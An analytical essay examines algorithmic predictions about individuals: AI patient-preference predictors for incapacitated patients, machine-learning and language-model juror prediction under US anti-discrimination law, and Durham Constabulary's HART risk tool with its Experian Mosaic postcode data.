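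As of April 2026, the team had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* provides some related evidence, using 50 synthetic patients based on the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. When GPT-4 had 28 of a patient's answers, it predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. Accuracy was 64% with 10 answers and 53% with 5, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

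The patient's own choices clearly improved the predictions, but the model needed many of them. Someone willing to answer 28 questions about survival and disability might as well write an advance directive, and critics have made a similar point about personalised predictors in general. The best reply is that the answers might help predict the patient's wishes in situations that a directive doesn't mention. But people who avoid writing directives may also avoid long questionnaires.

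*The Enduring Promise* suggests that "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve. It takes the figure from language models built from interviews, whose accuracy was divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated their answers 80% of the time, for example, such a model would be right 68% of the time, which is the usual estimate for relatives.

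*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that suggests treatments in line with a person's priorities. Getting someone to agree with a suggestion may be easier than predicting an answer they have already given in private. To interpret the figure, readers also need to know how often participants would have agreed with the most popular choice.

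### Evidence and reasons

Many critics would object to the demographic version even if it were more accurate than relatives, arguing that it uses the wrong kind of data. Earp and colleagues explain that some believe people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have used herself.

Suppose the comatose woman with a nephew abroad was a devout Catholic. If she could speak, she might well mention her faith when explaining whether she wanted a ventilator, but she would not mention her postcode. A model that relied on her postcode might predict her choice correctly, but for a reason that didn't matter to her.

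In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied in detail to such objections. They argue that a predictor uses a trait as evidence of what someone wants, not as a reason for wanting it. A patient born in the American Midwest might be more likely to refuse aggressive treatment, perhaps because people there are more reluctant to burden others. Using that fact doesn't imply that the birthplace caused the preference, or that the patient could not have chosen differently.

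They also imagine a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by correctly guessing which treatments you would choose. They assume most people would want the spouse to use whatever method worked best, even if it relied on facts that those people would never cite themselves. The analogy is persuasive for anyone who cares only about the result, which is all that matters in a game show, but some patients also care about how the decision is made.

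Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler give the example of Tilquin, an unconscious patient who was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of identifying the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55% chance if it doesn't. They say that using the birthplace better respects her autonomy, because autonomy concerns how her life goes and the surrogate's reasoning is not part of her life. They accept that it still goes against her wishes. Whether or not her wish about her birthplace counts as part of her autonomy, her surrogate still has to choose between following it and having a better chance of identifying the treatment she would want.

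Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, calls their defence convincing but objects that a patient may have preferences about how others work out what she wants, and may not want an algorithm to do it. The defenders agree that a patient's opposition would be a reason not to use a predictor, but point out that most people don't object. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using a predictor and 15.2% opposed it. Most supporters wanted their families to see the prediction, but only 7% of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objections.

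Survey respondents were asked to assume that a predictor would make relatives' judgments more accurate, which no one has yet demonstrated in a hospital. The 15.2% matter because a patient who never recorded her treatment wishes probably never recorded her views on algorithms either. Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalised predictor could also estimate how a patient would want others to decide for her, but this would require using an algorithm before knowing whether she objects to it.

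Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which surveyed German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, meaning that patients understand their options and decide for themselves, from autonomy as authenticity, meaning that decisions fit their preferences. Neither a predictor nor a relative can give an unconscious patient sovereignty, but a predictor might help with authenticity. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* takes a middle position, arguing that some narrower worries about autonomy remain and that any acceptable predictor would need restrictions and safeguards to address them.

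### The blue bus

Another objection comes from the law of evidence. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and she sues the Blue Bus Company, which runs 99% of the blue buses in her city. The Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. In a US civil case, Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the witness is right 70% of the time, there is still about a 98% chance that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company:

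(0.99 × 0.3) / (0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7) ≈ 0.98

Yet most American courts would not find the company liable on this evidence, even if its share of the buses were 999 in 1,000. Legal scholars generally think Jane needs evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who saw the company's name on it. They call evidence like hers "naked" statistical evidence because it describes a group and nothing ties it to the individual case.

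Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, argues that predictors face the same problem. He imagines that you wrote a directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly the condition you are now in. The hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your demographic characteristics want it. Sharadin stresses that nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, but he uses the case to ask what exactly would be wrong with doing so.

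The obvious complaint, that you aren't getting what you want, may be wrong, because people can be mistaken about their own preferences. Sharadin points out that the numbers can always be set so that the hospital is more likely to be right than your directive. Suppose 99% of people's directives match what they really want. If the chance that you want the care was 99.94% before taking your refusal into account, it is still about 94% afterwards. You might complain instead that the hospital ignored your directive. Sharadin replies that if you wrote it only to get the care you wanted, overriding it serves that purpose better. He still feels, "depending on my mood", that you have a real complaint.

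He concludes that if naked statistics are a serious problem in court, they should worry us in hospitals for the same reason, but that if the legal worry is confused, the medical one probably is too.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* suggests a better account of the complaint. Citing the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, it argues that a directive is an act as well as evidence, because by writing one you make a decision about your future care. Similarly, election officials count the vote a voter cast even if they are nearly certain she ticked the wrong box. On this view, overriding your directive wrongs you even if the statistics are right, because you had already decided.

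If that is correct, Sharadin's example has little bearing on patients who left no instructions, since a prediction about them overrides nothing. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler give three further replies. First, a predictor would use individual evidence whenever it was available, so it would seldom rely on naked statistics alone. Second, only a strong default would exclude what the family knows. Third, a court presumes that the defendant is not liable until evidence shows otherwise, whereas many treatment decisions start with no such presumption. For example, if a patient with moderate dementia needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, doctors have to decide whether to use one, with no presumption either way.

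The argument about presumptions is good, but it fits the only working model badly. As the three acknowledge, doctors normally attempt resuscitation unless they have clear evidence that the patient would refuse. Predicting that a patient would accept therefore changes nothing, and the Swiss model could affect care only when it predicts refusal. The legal analogy is strongest in those cases, because the prediction has to overcome a presumption, much as Jane's evidence does. Sharadin leaves open how confident a prediction should have to be and notes that the threshold might vary with what is at stake, but 51% looks far too low for withholding resuscitation.

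A predictor could be most useful for patients with no relatives, friends or recorded wishes, but decisions about their treatment would also rely most heavily on statistics.

### Whose wishes the model would miss

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reviewed 16 publications and found that the risk of reinforcing existing bias was a recurring objection. In *Surrogate Perspectives*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients, and only one raised this objection, saying that "algorithms can be discriminatory". Five feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The sample was small and entirely urban, but 14 of the 26 were African American, so it included people whom such bias might affect most.

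The five people who opposed the predictor had more varied reasons than the study's summary suggests. Two thought surrogates should choose what was medically best, one doubted that anyone would know enough about a patient without close relatives, and one was the person worried about discrimination.

The fear about expensive care is reasonable. The review of publications lists lower costs among the arguments for predictors, because they could prevent unnecessary treatment. A hospital that saves money whenever a model predicts refusal has a reason to accept such predictions without much checking. Twenty-four of the 26 people interviewed said the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a predictor, and some saw this as protection against the denial of care.

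This protection may matter more to some groups. *Surrogate Perspectives* reports that the wish to have loved ones decide is especially strong in marginalised groups. African Americans more often suspect that the health system limits the treatment they can get. A strong default would therefore conflict more often with how Black patients want decisions made for them, even if it predicted everyone's treatment wishes equally well.

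A model trained mostly on data from the majority population could be less accurate for everyone else. The German study makes a similar point about patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or gender, and about people poorly represented in the data because of migration or culture. Relatives might also be less accurate for some groups, so a fair comparison would measure the accuracy of both the model and relatives in each group.

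*Surrogate Perspectives* cites evidence that African Americans tend to want more aggressive care at the end of life, partly because they don't trust medical staff to do everything they can. Better data could help a model predict this preference accurately, but doctors who followed the prediction would still be acting on a wish that exists partly because of past mistreatment. If they discounted the wish for that reason, they would be overriding Black patients while deferring to white ones, which would be unlikely to restore trust.

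The same finding makes it hard to decide whether a predictor should use race. If Black patients want treatment more often than white patients with otherwise identical profiles, a predictor that leaves out race would underestimate how likely they are to want it, and more of them would go without care they wanted. If the predictor includes race, two patients with otherwise identical records could receive different care because of their race, which is disparate treatment. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, calls the choice of inputs the "scope" problem and the choice of how much each should count the "weight" problem. He adds that both may have several reasonable answers. Two hospitals could then build equally defensible models that make different predictions about whether the same patient would want a ventilator.

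Race might matter less to a prediction if the model also had information from the patient. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reviewed 68 studies of models that predict how patients will rate their health or satisfaction after events such as knee surgery. Where researchers checked which inputs mattered most, patients' earlier ratings usually came first or second. Ethnicity and socioeconomic factors almost never appeared in the top five, and in two studies the models performed about as well without them. Only six of the 68 studies examined fairness. These models also predict how people feel after treatment, which is different from whether they would choose it. A patient who never discussed her wishes has left no earlier answers to use, so her prediction would still depend on demographics.

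Personalised predictors could create a new gap between patients, because a model can learn much more from someone who has written thousands of emails than from someone who rarely writes anything down. Critics quoted in *The Enduring Promise* worry that a language model might default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and his co-authors reply that developers can adjust how strongly the personal material influences the model. That may help patients who have written a lot, but it cannot supply the missing material for those who have written little.

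### Why nobody can mark the answers

*The Enduring Promise* explains why later events seldom show whether a prediction was right. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, she can never confirm the prediction. If she recovers, the experience may have changed her, and her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Predictions by relatives are just as hard to check, and the paper argues for comparing the available methods as well as possible.

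That means continuing to test predictions on people who can still answer. Another proposal is to ask people who are close to losing capacity what they want, and compare their answers with predictions based on earlier data. Once a hospital starts using a predictor, the hospital's records will be a poor test of it, because a relative who has seen the prediction may go along with it, and her agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

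Matching survey answers, even perfectly, might not be the right goal. In the study of older Swiss adults, only 9.3% correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after being resuscitated outside it, and people who overestimated that chance were more likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on such answers learns to predict wishes based partly on a mistake. *The Enduring Promise* says that a predictor should aim for choices that fit a patient's deeper values. For example, it should not rule out an intravenous drug because the patient has a morbid fear of needles. This aim is hard to test, because researchers have a record of what people said but no comparable record of what they would have said if they had been calm and well informed.

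Testing for unequal accuracy must come before a hospital uses the model, and it requires far more people than testing overall accuracy. In a sample of 1,811, a minority that makes up 3% of the population would have about 54 members. If the model predicted correctly for 70% of them, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points. The best Swiss model's apparent gain over always guessing "yes" was about five points, so a study of that size could not show whether the gain extended to the minority.

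## Predicting how jurors will lean

Lawyers can question a prospective juror, but she can't tell them how she will vote, because she hasn't heard the evidence, and judges generally don't let lawyers ask her to promise a verdict. Lawyers therefore have to guess which side she leans towards from what else they know about her. US law forbids them to use her race or sex for this, but in most courts they may use her age, job or income.

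### How lawyers remove jurors

A US court summons a random group of local people, and the judge and lawyers question them in a process called *voir dire*. In California, the judge asks questions first and each side's lawyers follow, according to GovBuddy's *AB 223* (2025).

Lawyers can then ask the judge to remove a juror "for cause", for example because she is the defendant's cousin. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory strikes, which let a lawyer remove a juror without stating a reason (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 645*, 2025). Both sides can therefore only remove the jurors they fear most, not choose the ones they want.

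Lawyers often have little time to assess jurors. Daniel Wolfe of Magna Legal Services, a jury consultancy, said in the ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* (2023) that his clients usually receive the list of jurors on the day of the trial. A lawyer without time to learn jurors' opinions can still see roughly how old they are and read their occupations.

### Race and sex

In the US Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had used peremptory strikes to remove all four Black people from the pool at a Black man's trial. The Court ruled that the Constitution forbids striking jurors because of their race, and it set out a three-step test, which vLex's *Batson v. Kentucky 476 U.S. 79 (1986)* summarises:

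1. The defendant points to circumstances suggesting that the prosecutor struck jurors because of their race.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral explanation.
3. The judge decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

A prosecutor can't satisfy the second step by saying that he expected Black jurors to favour a Black defendant. The Court therefore ruled out statistical discrimination, even if the expectation is accurate.

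The Court extended the rule to civil trials in 1991 and to sex in 1994, as the O'Connor Institute's *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B* recounts. In *J.E.B.*, the 1994 case, the state sought child support from a man who denied being the father. It used nine of its ten strikes on men, and an all-female jury found against him. Alabama argued that men might be more sympathetic to an alleged father, but the Court held that the state could not strike jurors because of a leaning predicted from their sex.

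Most socioeconomic features have no such protection. Courts have allowed strikes based on age and marital status, according to Wilson Elser's *How Model Rule 8.4(g) Applies to Peremptory Challenges in Jury Selection*. The *Ventura Batson Wheeler Outline 2016*, a guide to California law at the time, lists groups defined by education, employment and income among those courts had declined to protect.

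This leaves a large gap in the *Batson* test. Suppose a jury pool contains 8 Black people and 32 others, and 4 people from each group live on the east side of the city. A lawyer who uses eight strikes to remove everyone from the east side removes half of the Black jurors and an eighth of the rest. If the judge believes the lawyer cared only about the address, the strikes are lawful under *Batson*, even though the address worked as a proxy for race.

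### Reasons that states now presume invalid

Under Washington State's General Rule 37, a judge no longer has to find that a lawyer discriminated on purpose. *Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection* explains that the judge instead asks whether an objective observer "could view" race or ethnicity as a factor in the strike. The rule also lists reasons for a strike that judges must presume invalid because of their historical link to discrimination. These include living in a high-crime neighbourhood, receiving state benefits and having a child outside marriage (Washington Courts, *GR 37*).

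The California Legislature followed with *AB 3070* (2020), which declared that many routine reasons for striking jurors reflect group stereotypes. The law applies to jury selection from January 2022 and covers sex, religion and sexual orientation as well as race. It requires less proof than *Batson* does. An objection succeeds if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see group membership as a factor. The law sets this threshold above a mere possibility but below an even chance.

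GovBuddy's *SB 645* (2025) reproduces the current text, which lists 13 presumptively invalid reasons for striking a juror. They include her neighbourhood, unemployment in her family, and work in a field that disproportionately employs or serves a protected group. A lawyer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to group membership, is specific to the juror, and bears on her ability to be fair. A prediction based only on a demographic profile would probably fail this test, because it applies equally to everyone with the same profile.

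Lawyers can still describe a suspect reason in different words. In *People v. Uriostegui*, a California court considered a strike for "lack of life experience", which may simply mean the juror had no job.

The California law also leaves out most civil trials. It would have extended to all of them in January 2026, but in October 2025 the state made the exemption permanent, with exceptions for civil rights cases, civil commitment and damages for hate crimes. The California Legislature's final analysis (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as California Defense Counsel and Consumer Attorneys of California, which represent lawyers who usually oppose each other in court. Both sides evidently wanted to keep their freedom to strike jurors. However, the law still covers workplace discrimination suits, and the best recent test of juror prediction used a dispute over a dismissal.

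### Three consultants and two algorithms

Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, compared professional jury consultants with software. They recruited 410 people online to act as jurors in one wrongful-termination case. Each person first answered questions about their background, their experiences and their opinions on subjects such as discrimination and people who sue companies. They then read a summary of the case and gave a verdict without discussing it with other jurors.

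Three consultants read the questionnaires and case materials and predicted whether each juror would side with the plaintiff (the dismissed employee) or the defence (the employer). The researchers counted the majority view as the consultants' prediction.

They also trained two standard machine-learning methods on the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors. The first, a random forest, combines many decision trees, each built from random samples of the jurors and questions. The second, nearest neighbours, finds the jurors whose answers were most similar to a new juror's and predicts the verdict most of them gave. The researchers tested all the predictions on the other 137 jurors.

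The consultants were right about 69.3% of these jurors, the random forest about 81.8% and nearest neighbours about 79.6%. To interpret these figures, we need to know how often someone would be right by always guessing the more common verdict. Murthy and colleagues compared the models with the consultants and not with this benchmark, but it follows from the other scores they reported. Precision, p, is the share of jurors predicted to favour one side who really did. Recall, r, is the share of that side's real supporters whom the method identified. If A is accuracy, then that side's share of all jurors is

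share = (1 − A) / (1 + r/p − 2r)

The consultants had a precision of 0.720 and a recall of 0.756, which implies that 57% of jurors were in the positive class. The two algorithms' scores give the same share, and a count of 78 out of 137 jurors fits all three sets of scores. These 78 appear to be the jurors who sided with the plaintiff, because the paper describes nearest neighbours as especially good at identifying plaintiff-leaning jurors, and that algorithm had the highest recall. The numbers of errors can be calculated from the same scores.

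| Who predicted | Correct | Plaintiff jurors misjudged (of 78) | Defence jurors misjudged (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "plaintiff" | 56.9% | 0 | 59 |
| Consultants' majority vote | 69.3% | 19 | 23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 9 | 19 |
| Random forest | 81.8% | 11 | 14 |

The consultants therefore beat the simplest possible guess by about 12 percentage points, and the random forest beat it by 25. The forest's lead over the consultants is unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval of about 6 to 20 points).

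The two sides' lawyers would care about different columns of the table. The employer's lawyer most wants to avoid mistaking a juror who favours the employee for one who favours the employer, so nearest neighbours would serve that lawyer at least as well as the more accurate random forest. The employee's lawyer most wants to avoid the opposite error and would do better with the random forest.

Murthy and colleagues say the comparison was made under "identical informational constraints". The consultants and the algorithms did have the same questionnaires, but the algorithms had also learned from 273 verdicts in the same case, and the consultants had seen none of them. Consultants who had studied those verdicts might have closed some of the gap. The gap may therefore be due as much to the value of testing a case on mock jurors as to the weaknesses of human judgment.

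The algorithms' advantage also depended on a long questionnaire. When the researchers trained them on random halves of the opinion questions, average accuracy fell to 71.4% for the random forest and 72.3% for nearest neighbours, only slightly better than the consultants, who had read the full questionnaire. In a court that allows each side only a few questions, software might do little better than consultants.

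It is also unclear how many participants were undecided. According to the paper, 410 people filled in the questionnaire and the researchers excluded anyone who chose "neither" instead of a side, yet the training and test groups add up to exactly 410. Perhaps nobody chose "neither", or 410 is the number left after the exclusions. Any exclusions would matter because a lawyer in court can't set undecided jurors aside before making predictions. If a fifth of the original participants had been undecided, the random forest would have correctly predicted the verdicts of only about 65% of everyone who took part.

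### Opinions, race and sex

Murthy and colleagues left race and gender out of their main models, then added them to see what changed. Accuracy stayed at 81.8% for the random forest and 79.6% for nearest neighbours. They refer readers to "Appendix X" for details, but the paper has no appendix with that name.

The paper lists 14 questions that together account for 99% of the random forest's feature importance, a measure of how much each input helps to separate the two groups of jurors. All 14 asked for opinions. The top question asked whether diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups. The paper labels the second question "demographic", but it asked for an opinion on whether employers should consider race in hiring and promotion.

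This shows only that race and sex added nothing to the model's predictions of verdicts once it had a juror's opinions, much as the legal-aid office's group label added nothing to the receptionist's notes. Race and sex might still be useful when a lawyer doesn't know a juror's opinions, which is when relying on demographics is most tempting. Murthy and colleagues report no model that used demographics alone, in the main text or the appendices, so their study can't show how well such a guess would do.

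Other research suggests that predicting jurors' leanings from demographics would work badly. In *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,041 online participants, using three civil cases about an insurance claim, a "wrongful birth" and a missed diagnosis. Demographic information did not predict participants' judgments, and neither did the brief questions many courts ask about jurors' previous legal experience and whether they think they are biased. Most questions about specific attitudes, such as views on lawsuits, did predict verdicts and damages.

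Salerno and colleagues also tested judicial rehabilitation, in which a judge tries to get jurors to set their biases aside. Afterwards, participants described themselves as less biased, but their attitudes influenced their decisions as much as before. Jurors' assurances that they can be fair are therefore weak evidence of how fairly they will decide.

Even opinions may not always predict verdicts well. In a 1980 study, 367 real jurors listened to recordings of four simulated trials. Their attitudes and personal characteristics together accounted for only 5% to 16% of the variation in their verdicts. Predictions in the wrongful-termination study were much better, probably in part because its questions closely matched the case.

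Politics has some influence in real trials. Foresta's *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2025) used chance day-to-day variation in the makeup of North Carolina's jury pools. One additional political independent in the pool lowered the conviction rate by 2.85 percentage points. Additional Democrats also seemed to lower it, but that could have been chance. For civil cases, the consultancy Courtroom Sciences reports in *Predicting Jurors Verdict Leanings in the Trump Era* (2025) that political attitudes can now predict verdict leanings, whereas earlier research had found little difference between Republicans and Democrats. It still warns lawyers against giving politics too much weight.

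Lawyers who select jurors by their opinions instead of their demographics may still exclude a racial group. Someone's view on whether employers should consider race is probably related to their own race. If so, an employer's lawyer who followed the random forest could remove a disproportionate number of Black jurors without recording anyone's race. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they did not compare the model's errors or predictions across racial groups. Their test group was also small for such a comparison. If 13% of its members were Black, it contained about 18 Black jurors.

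The same problem arises in criminal trials with opinions about the police. *Downstream Effects of Frayed Relations* reports an experiment in which 649 Black and White Americans considered a drug case against a Black defendant that relied on an FBI agent and an informant. The researchers concluded that removing people who are sceptical of the police risks excluding Black jurors disproportionately and leaving juries with too many people who trust officers blindly. Washington and California presume that distrust of the police is an invalid reason for a peremptory strike. A lawyer there who used a model based on such opinions could not safely act on its predictions, even if they were accurate.

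### Juror scores and simulated juries

Companies already sell predictions about individual jurors. A 2023 ABA Journal article describes software from Momus Analytics that ranks potential jurors. The company said it did not use age, race, religion, sex or country of origin, but its rankings could still disadvantage a racial group through other features that correlate with race.

Jury-X, a service for plaintiffs' lawyers, searches jurors' social media and public records before trial. During questioning, its software evaluates their answers and gives each juror an "X-Bias Score", according to Legaltech Hub's *Jury-X*. Neither description includes a test of the scores against real verdicts.

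The 2023 article also covers Jurypicks, a start-up that planned to sell jury-selection training and used a wrongful-termination case as its example. Its founder, Ashwin Murthy, appears to be the first author of the mock-jury study. Murthy and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest, and the company may have had no connection with the study. They have promised to publish their data and code, which would let independent researchers check the results.

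Richard Gabriel, a trial consultant quoted in the article, thinks software is good at gathering data but doubts that it can rate people. For example, a juror's job may show that she manages others, but not whether she has the personality to lead a jury. He answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether research on social media could predict what jurors will decide.

Lawyers remain responsible when they use such tools. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 517, published in July 2025, addresses programs that rank jurors in a discriminatory way without the lawyer's knowledge. Lawyers should use "due diligence" to understand in general how the program works, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*. They commit misconduct if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that a strike was unlawful. The ethics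 rule forbids discrimination based on socioeconomic status, but the opinion permits strikes that no other law forbids, so in most states a lawyer may still strike a juror for being poor.

Knowing roughly how a program works may not be enough to detect a problem. A lawyer could learn that it uses voting records, home ownership and occupation, and still not know whether it gives worse scores to Black jurors. To find out, someone would have to compare the scores of jurors from different groups, preferably jurors whose verdicts are known.

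Other products simulate jurors with language models. *Designing Persuasion* (Yoon, 2026) describes a trial team testing three versions of an opening statement on dozens of synthetic jurors. If the simulation is wrong, the team may choose a worse statement, but this doesn't remove anyone from the jury. The vendor Viewpoints also shows lawyers which juror profiles shift the simulated vote, and calls the result "your voir dire map". A lawyer who follows such a map could strike a real prospective juror because of how a language model portrayed similar people.

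There is little evidence that these simulations predict real juries. InfoTrack, a legal software company, cites a test published in May 2026 in which a simulated panel and a live mock jury reached the same verdict. The test covered only one case, and two panels choosing at random between two verdicts would agree half the time. InfoTrack accepts that one result isn't proof and adds that vendors call their own figures "directional".

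In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested simulated jurors on a much larger scale. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed criminal cases, along with defendants and 12 jurors ranging from very conservative to very liberal. Twenty language models then played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, some with a statement from the defendant and some without. Each defendant had a score for whether their background would appeal more to conservatives or liberals.

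Strongly conservative jurors always gave the most severe verdicts, and strongly liberal ones usually gave the least severe. Defendants' statements tended to work better on jurors whose politics matched the defendant's background. For most models, this match mattered more than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. The statement left about 70% to 80% of verdicts unchanged.

Wu points out that these patterns resemble findings about human jurors, but the instructions given to the model may have produced some of them. One juror's profile describes a 28-year-old white woman who rents a flat in Chicago, has attended Black Lives Matter protests, is liberal and is "likely to emphasize defendant rights". A model that portrays her as lenient is following its instructions, so her leniency isn't evidence of how real women like her would vote.

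Wu didn't compare the simulated verdicts with real ones. Simulated juries could exaggerate political differences, as language models exaggerated the effect of profiles in the European survey experiment. Lawyers who relied on them could then strike people for leanings they don't have.

Simulations also reproduce deliberation poorly. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) used language models to recreate *Twelve Angry Men*, a film in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The most common result was a hung jury, because the other simulated jurors rarely changed their minds. Only one model, Llama-4-Scout, produced a verdict. Most American juries in criminal trials must be unanimous, so even an accurate prediction of each juror's first leaning may not show what the jury will decide. The wrongful-termination study has the same limitation, since its jurors never met.

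### Who would benefit from cheaper predictions

A full jury-consulting service can cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than most public defenders and legal-aid lawyers can afford. Murthy and colleagues argue that standardised software could give these lawyers similar help. StrikeList AI makes the same pitch to solo lawyers, offering them the "jury intelligence" of large firms "at a fraction of the cost".

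The argument has some force because wealthy litigants already pay for advice about jurors, and banning software would leave that advantage in place. A public defender who would otherwise rely on hunches about jurors' age and occupation might also treat jurors more fairly by using a model based on their stated opinions.

But the accurate models in the wrongful-termination study were trained on data from 273 people who had given verdicts in the same case. Paying that many people $10 each would cost $2,730, which is much less than a consultant charges but a lot for a public defender with a hundred open cases. A cheap tool without this data would have to rely on verdicts from other cases or on general patterns, and the study didn't test whether such predictions work. A rich client could pay for both case-specific data and consultants, so cheaper software might help poorer clients without closing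 the gap.

Courts could give both sides much of the benefit without any software. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting lawyers ask jurors about specific attitudes that might affect the case. A longer questionnaire would cost a public defender almost nothing, and it would give lawyers less reason to guess a juror's views from her demographics. It would also force jurors to reveal more about themselves, and some of their answers could still be proxies for race.

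Giving lawyers equal access to predictions doesn't protect the people they remove. A woman struck from a jury because of her neighbourhood loses her place whether a corporation or a public defender paid for the prediction. States can prevent this by abolishing peremptory strikes. The National Association of Attorneys General's *The Evolving Debate over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges* explains that there is no constitutional right to them. Justice Thurgood Marshall called for their abolition in *Batson*, and Arizona ended them in 2022. Lawyers there who want to remove a juror they predict will favour the other side have to persuade a judge that the juror can't be impartial.

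## Income, education and address in bail, sentencing and policing

Courts and police forces use risk tools to predict behaviour rather than preferences, but these tools use many of the same facts about people as preference models, including their jobs, schooling and addresses. At least one police force's model also used consumer profiles that a company had built to help marketers predict people's tastes.

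### A marketing profile in the custody suite

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians from Cambridge. HART predicted whether people under arrest would offend within two years. It rated them high risk if it predicted a serious offence, such as robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk if it predicted a lesser one, and low risk if it predicted none. Only people rated moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered help with problems such as addiction or homelessness instead of prosecution.

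The model was a random forest, the same method that predicted mock jurors' verdicts. Oswald, Grace and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that it learned from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012 and used 34 predictors, mostly about past offending. The others included age, gender, the first part of the suspect's postcode and a second predictor based on where the suspect lived. That second predictor came from Mosaic, a product of the credit-reference company Experian, according to Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

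Experian's Mosaic sorts British postcodes, households and individuals into 66 types, which marketers use to target people by their interests and finances. Gizmodo describes "Aspiring Homemakers" as young professional couples likely to want baby products, and "Disconnected Youth" as under-25s with low incomes and modest credit histories. Big Brother Watch (2019), a civil liberties campaign, reported that the data behind the types included benefit claims, exam results, energy use, the ratio of gardens to buildings, and names linked to ethnicity. Experian described "Low Income Workers" as having few qualifications and being "heavy TV viewers".

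Durham stressed that HART did not use race, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a WIRED UK article. Yet one Mosaic type was called "Asian Heritage", so the code could be a close proxy for ethnicity. Whether it was in HART is less clear than the campaigners' accounts suggest, because the model distinguished only the 28 types most common in County Durham. Few people there are Asian, so "Asian Heritage" may not have been among them. Types based on low income were probably a bigger concern there.

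HART received a code, not the offensive description attached to it, and the model learned how often people with that code had returned to custody. After the criticism, Experian renamed "Asian Heritage" as "Large Family Living" and "Disconnected Youth" as "Youthful Endeavours". Renaming the categories does not change a model's predictions if the same people still share the same code.

The WIRED UK article reported that Durham police were removing the first part of the postcode from HART's inputs. Big Brother Watch later learned from a freedom of information request that the force had dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the campaign publicised its use in April 2018. If both changes went ahead, later versions of HART used neither location predictor.

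Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and meet ethical and legal requirements, according to Thompson (2022) in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials says in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that the force used it until 2021, but quotes the same explanation from Durham. Fair Trials obtained figures showing that HART had assessed 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times and rated them high risk 3,292 times.

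Similar inputs remain in use elsewhere. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* lists the Offender Assessment System, which UK probation services use to profile the risk of reoffending. The system covers housing, employment and finances. In *Citizen Insight, Segmentation (Mosaic) & Visualisation* (2025), Experian still offers Mosaic to public bodies to help them understand citizens and design services for them.

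### How good were the forecasts?

Durham tested HART on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, which it had not used to build the model. The forecasts were right 62.8% of the time, while always guessing "moderate" would have been right 48% of the time. In a later comparison, covering people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017, HART's accuracy fell to 53.8%, less than two points above the custody officers' 52.2%. A random choice among the three risk groups would be right only a third of the time, though Fair Trials called HART's later result "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin". If about 48% of the later group were also moderate risk, HART was about six points more accurate than always guessing "moderate".

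Thompson also reports that, of the people who later returned to custody for a serious offence, HART had rated 89.8% as high risk and officers 81.2%. These percentages almost certainly measure something else. Officers rated only 6.4% of suspects as high risk in a sample from autumn 2016, while about 12% of the 2013 suspects returned for a serious offence. At rates like those, officers could have rated at most slightly more than half of the people who returned for a serious offence as high risk.

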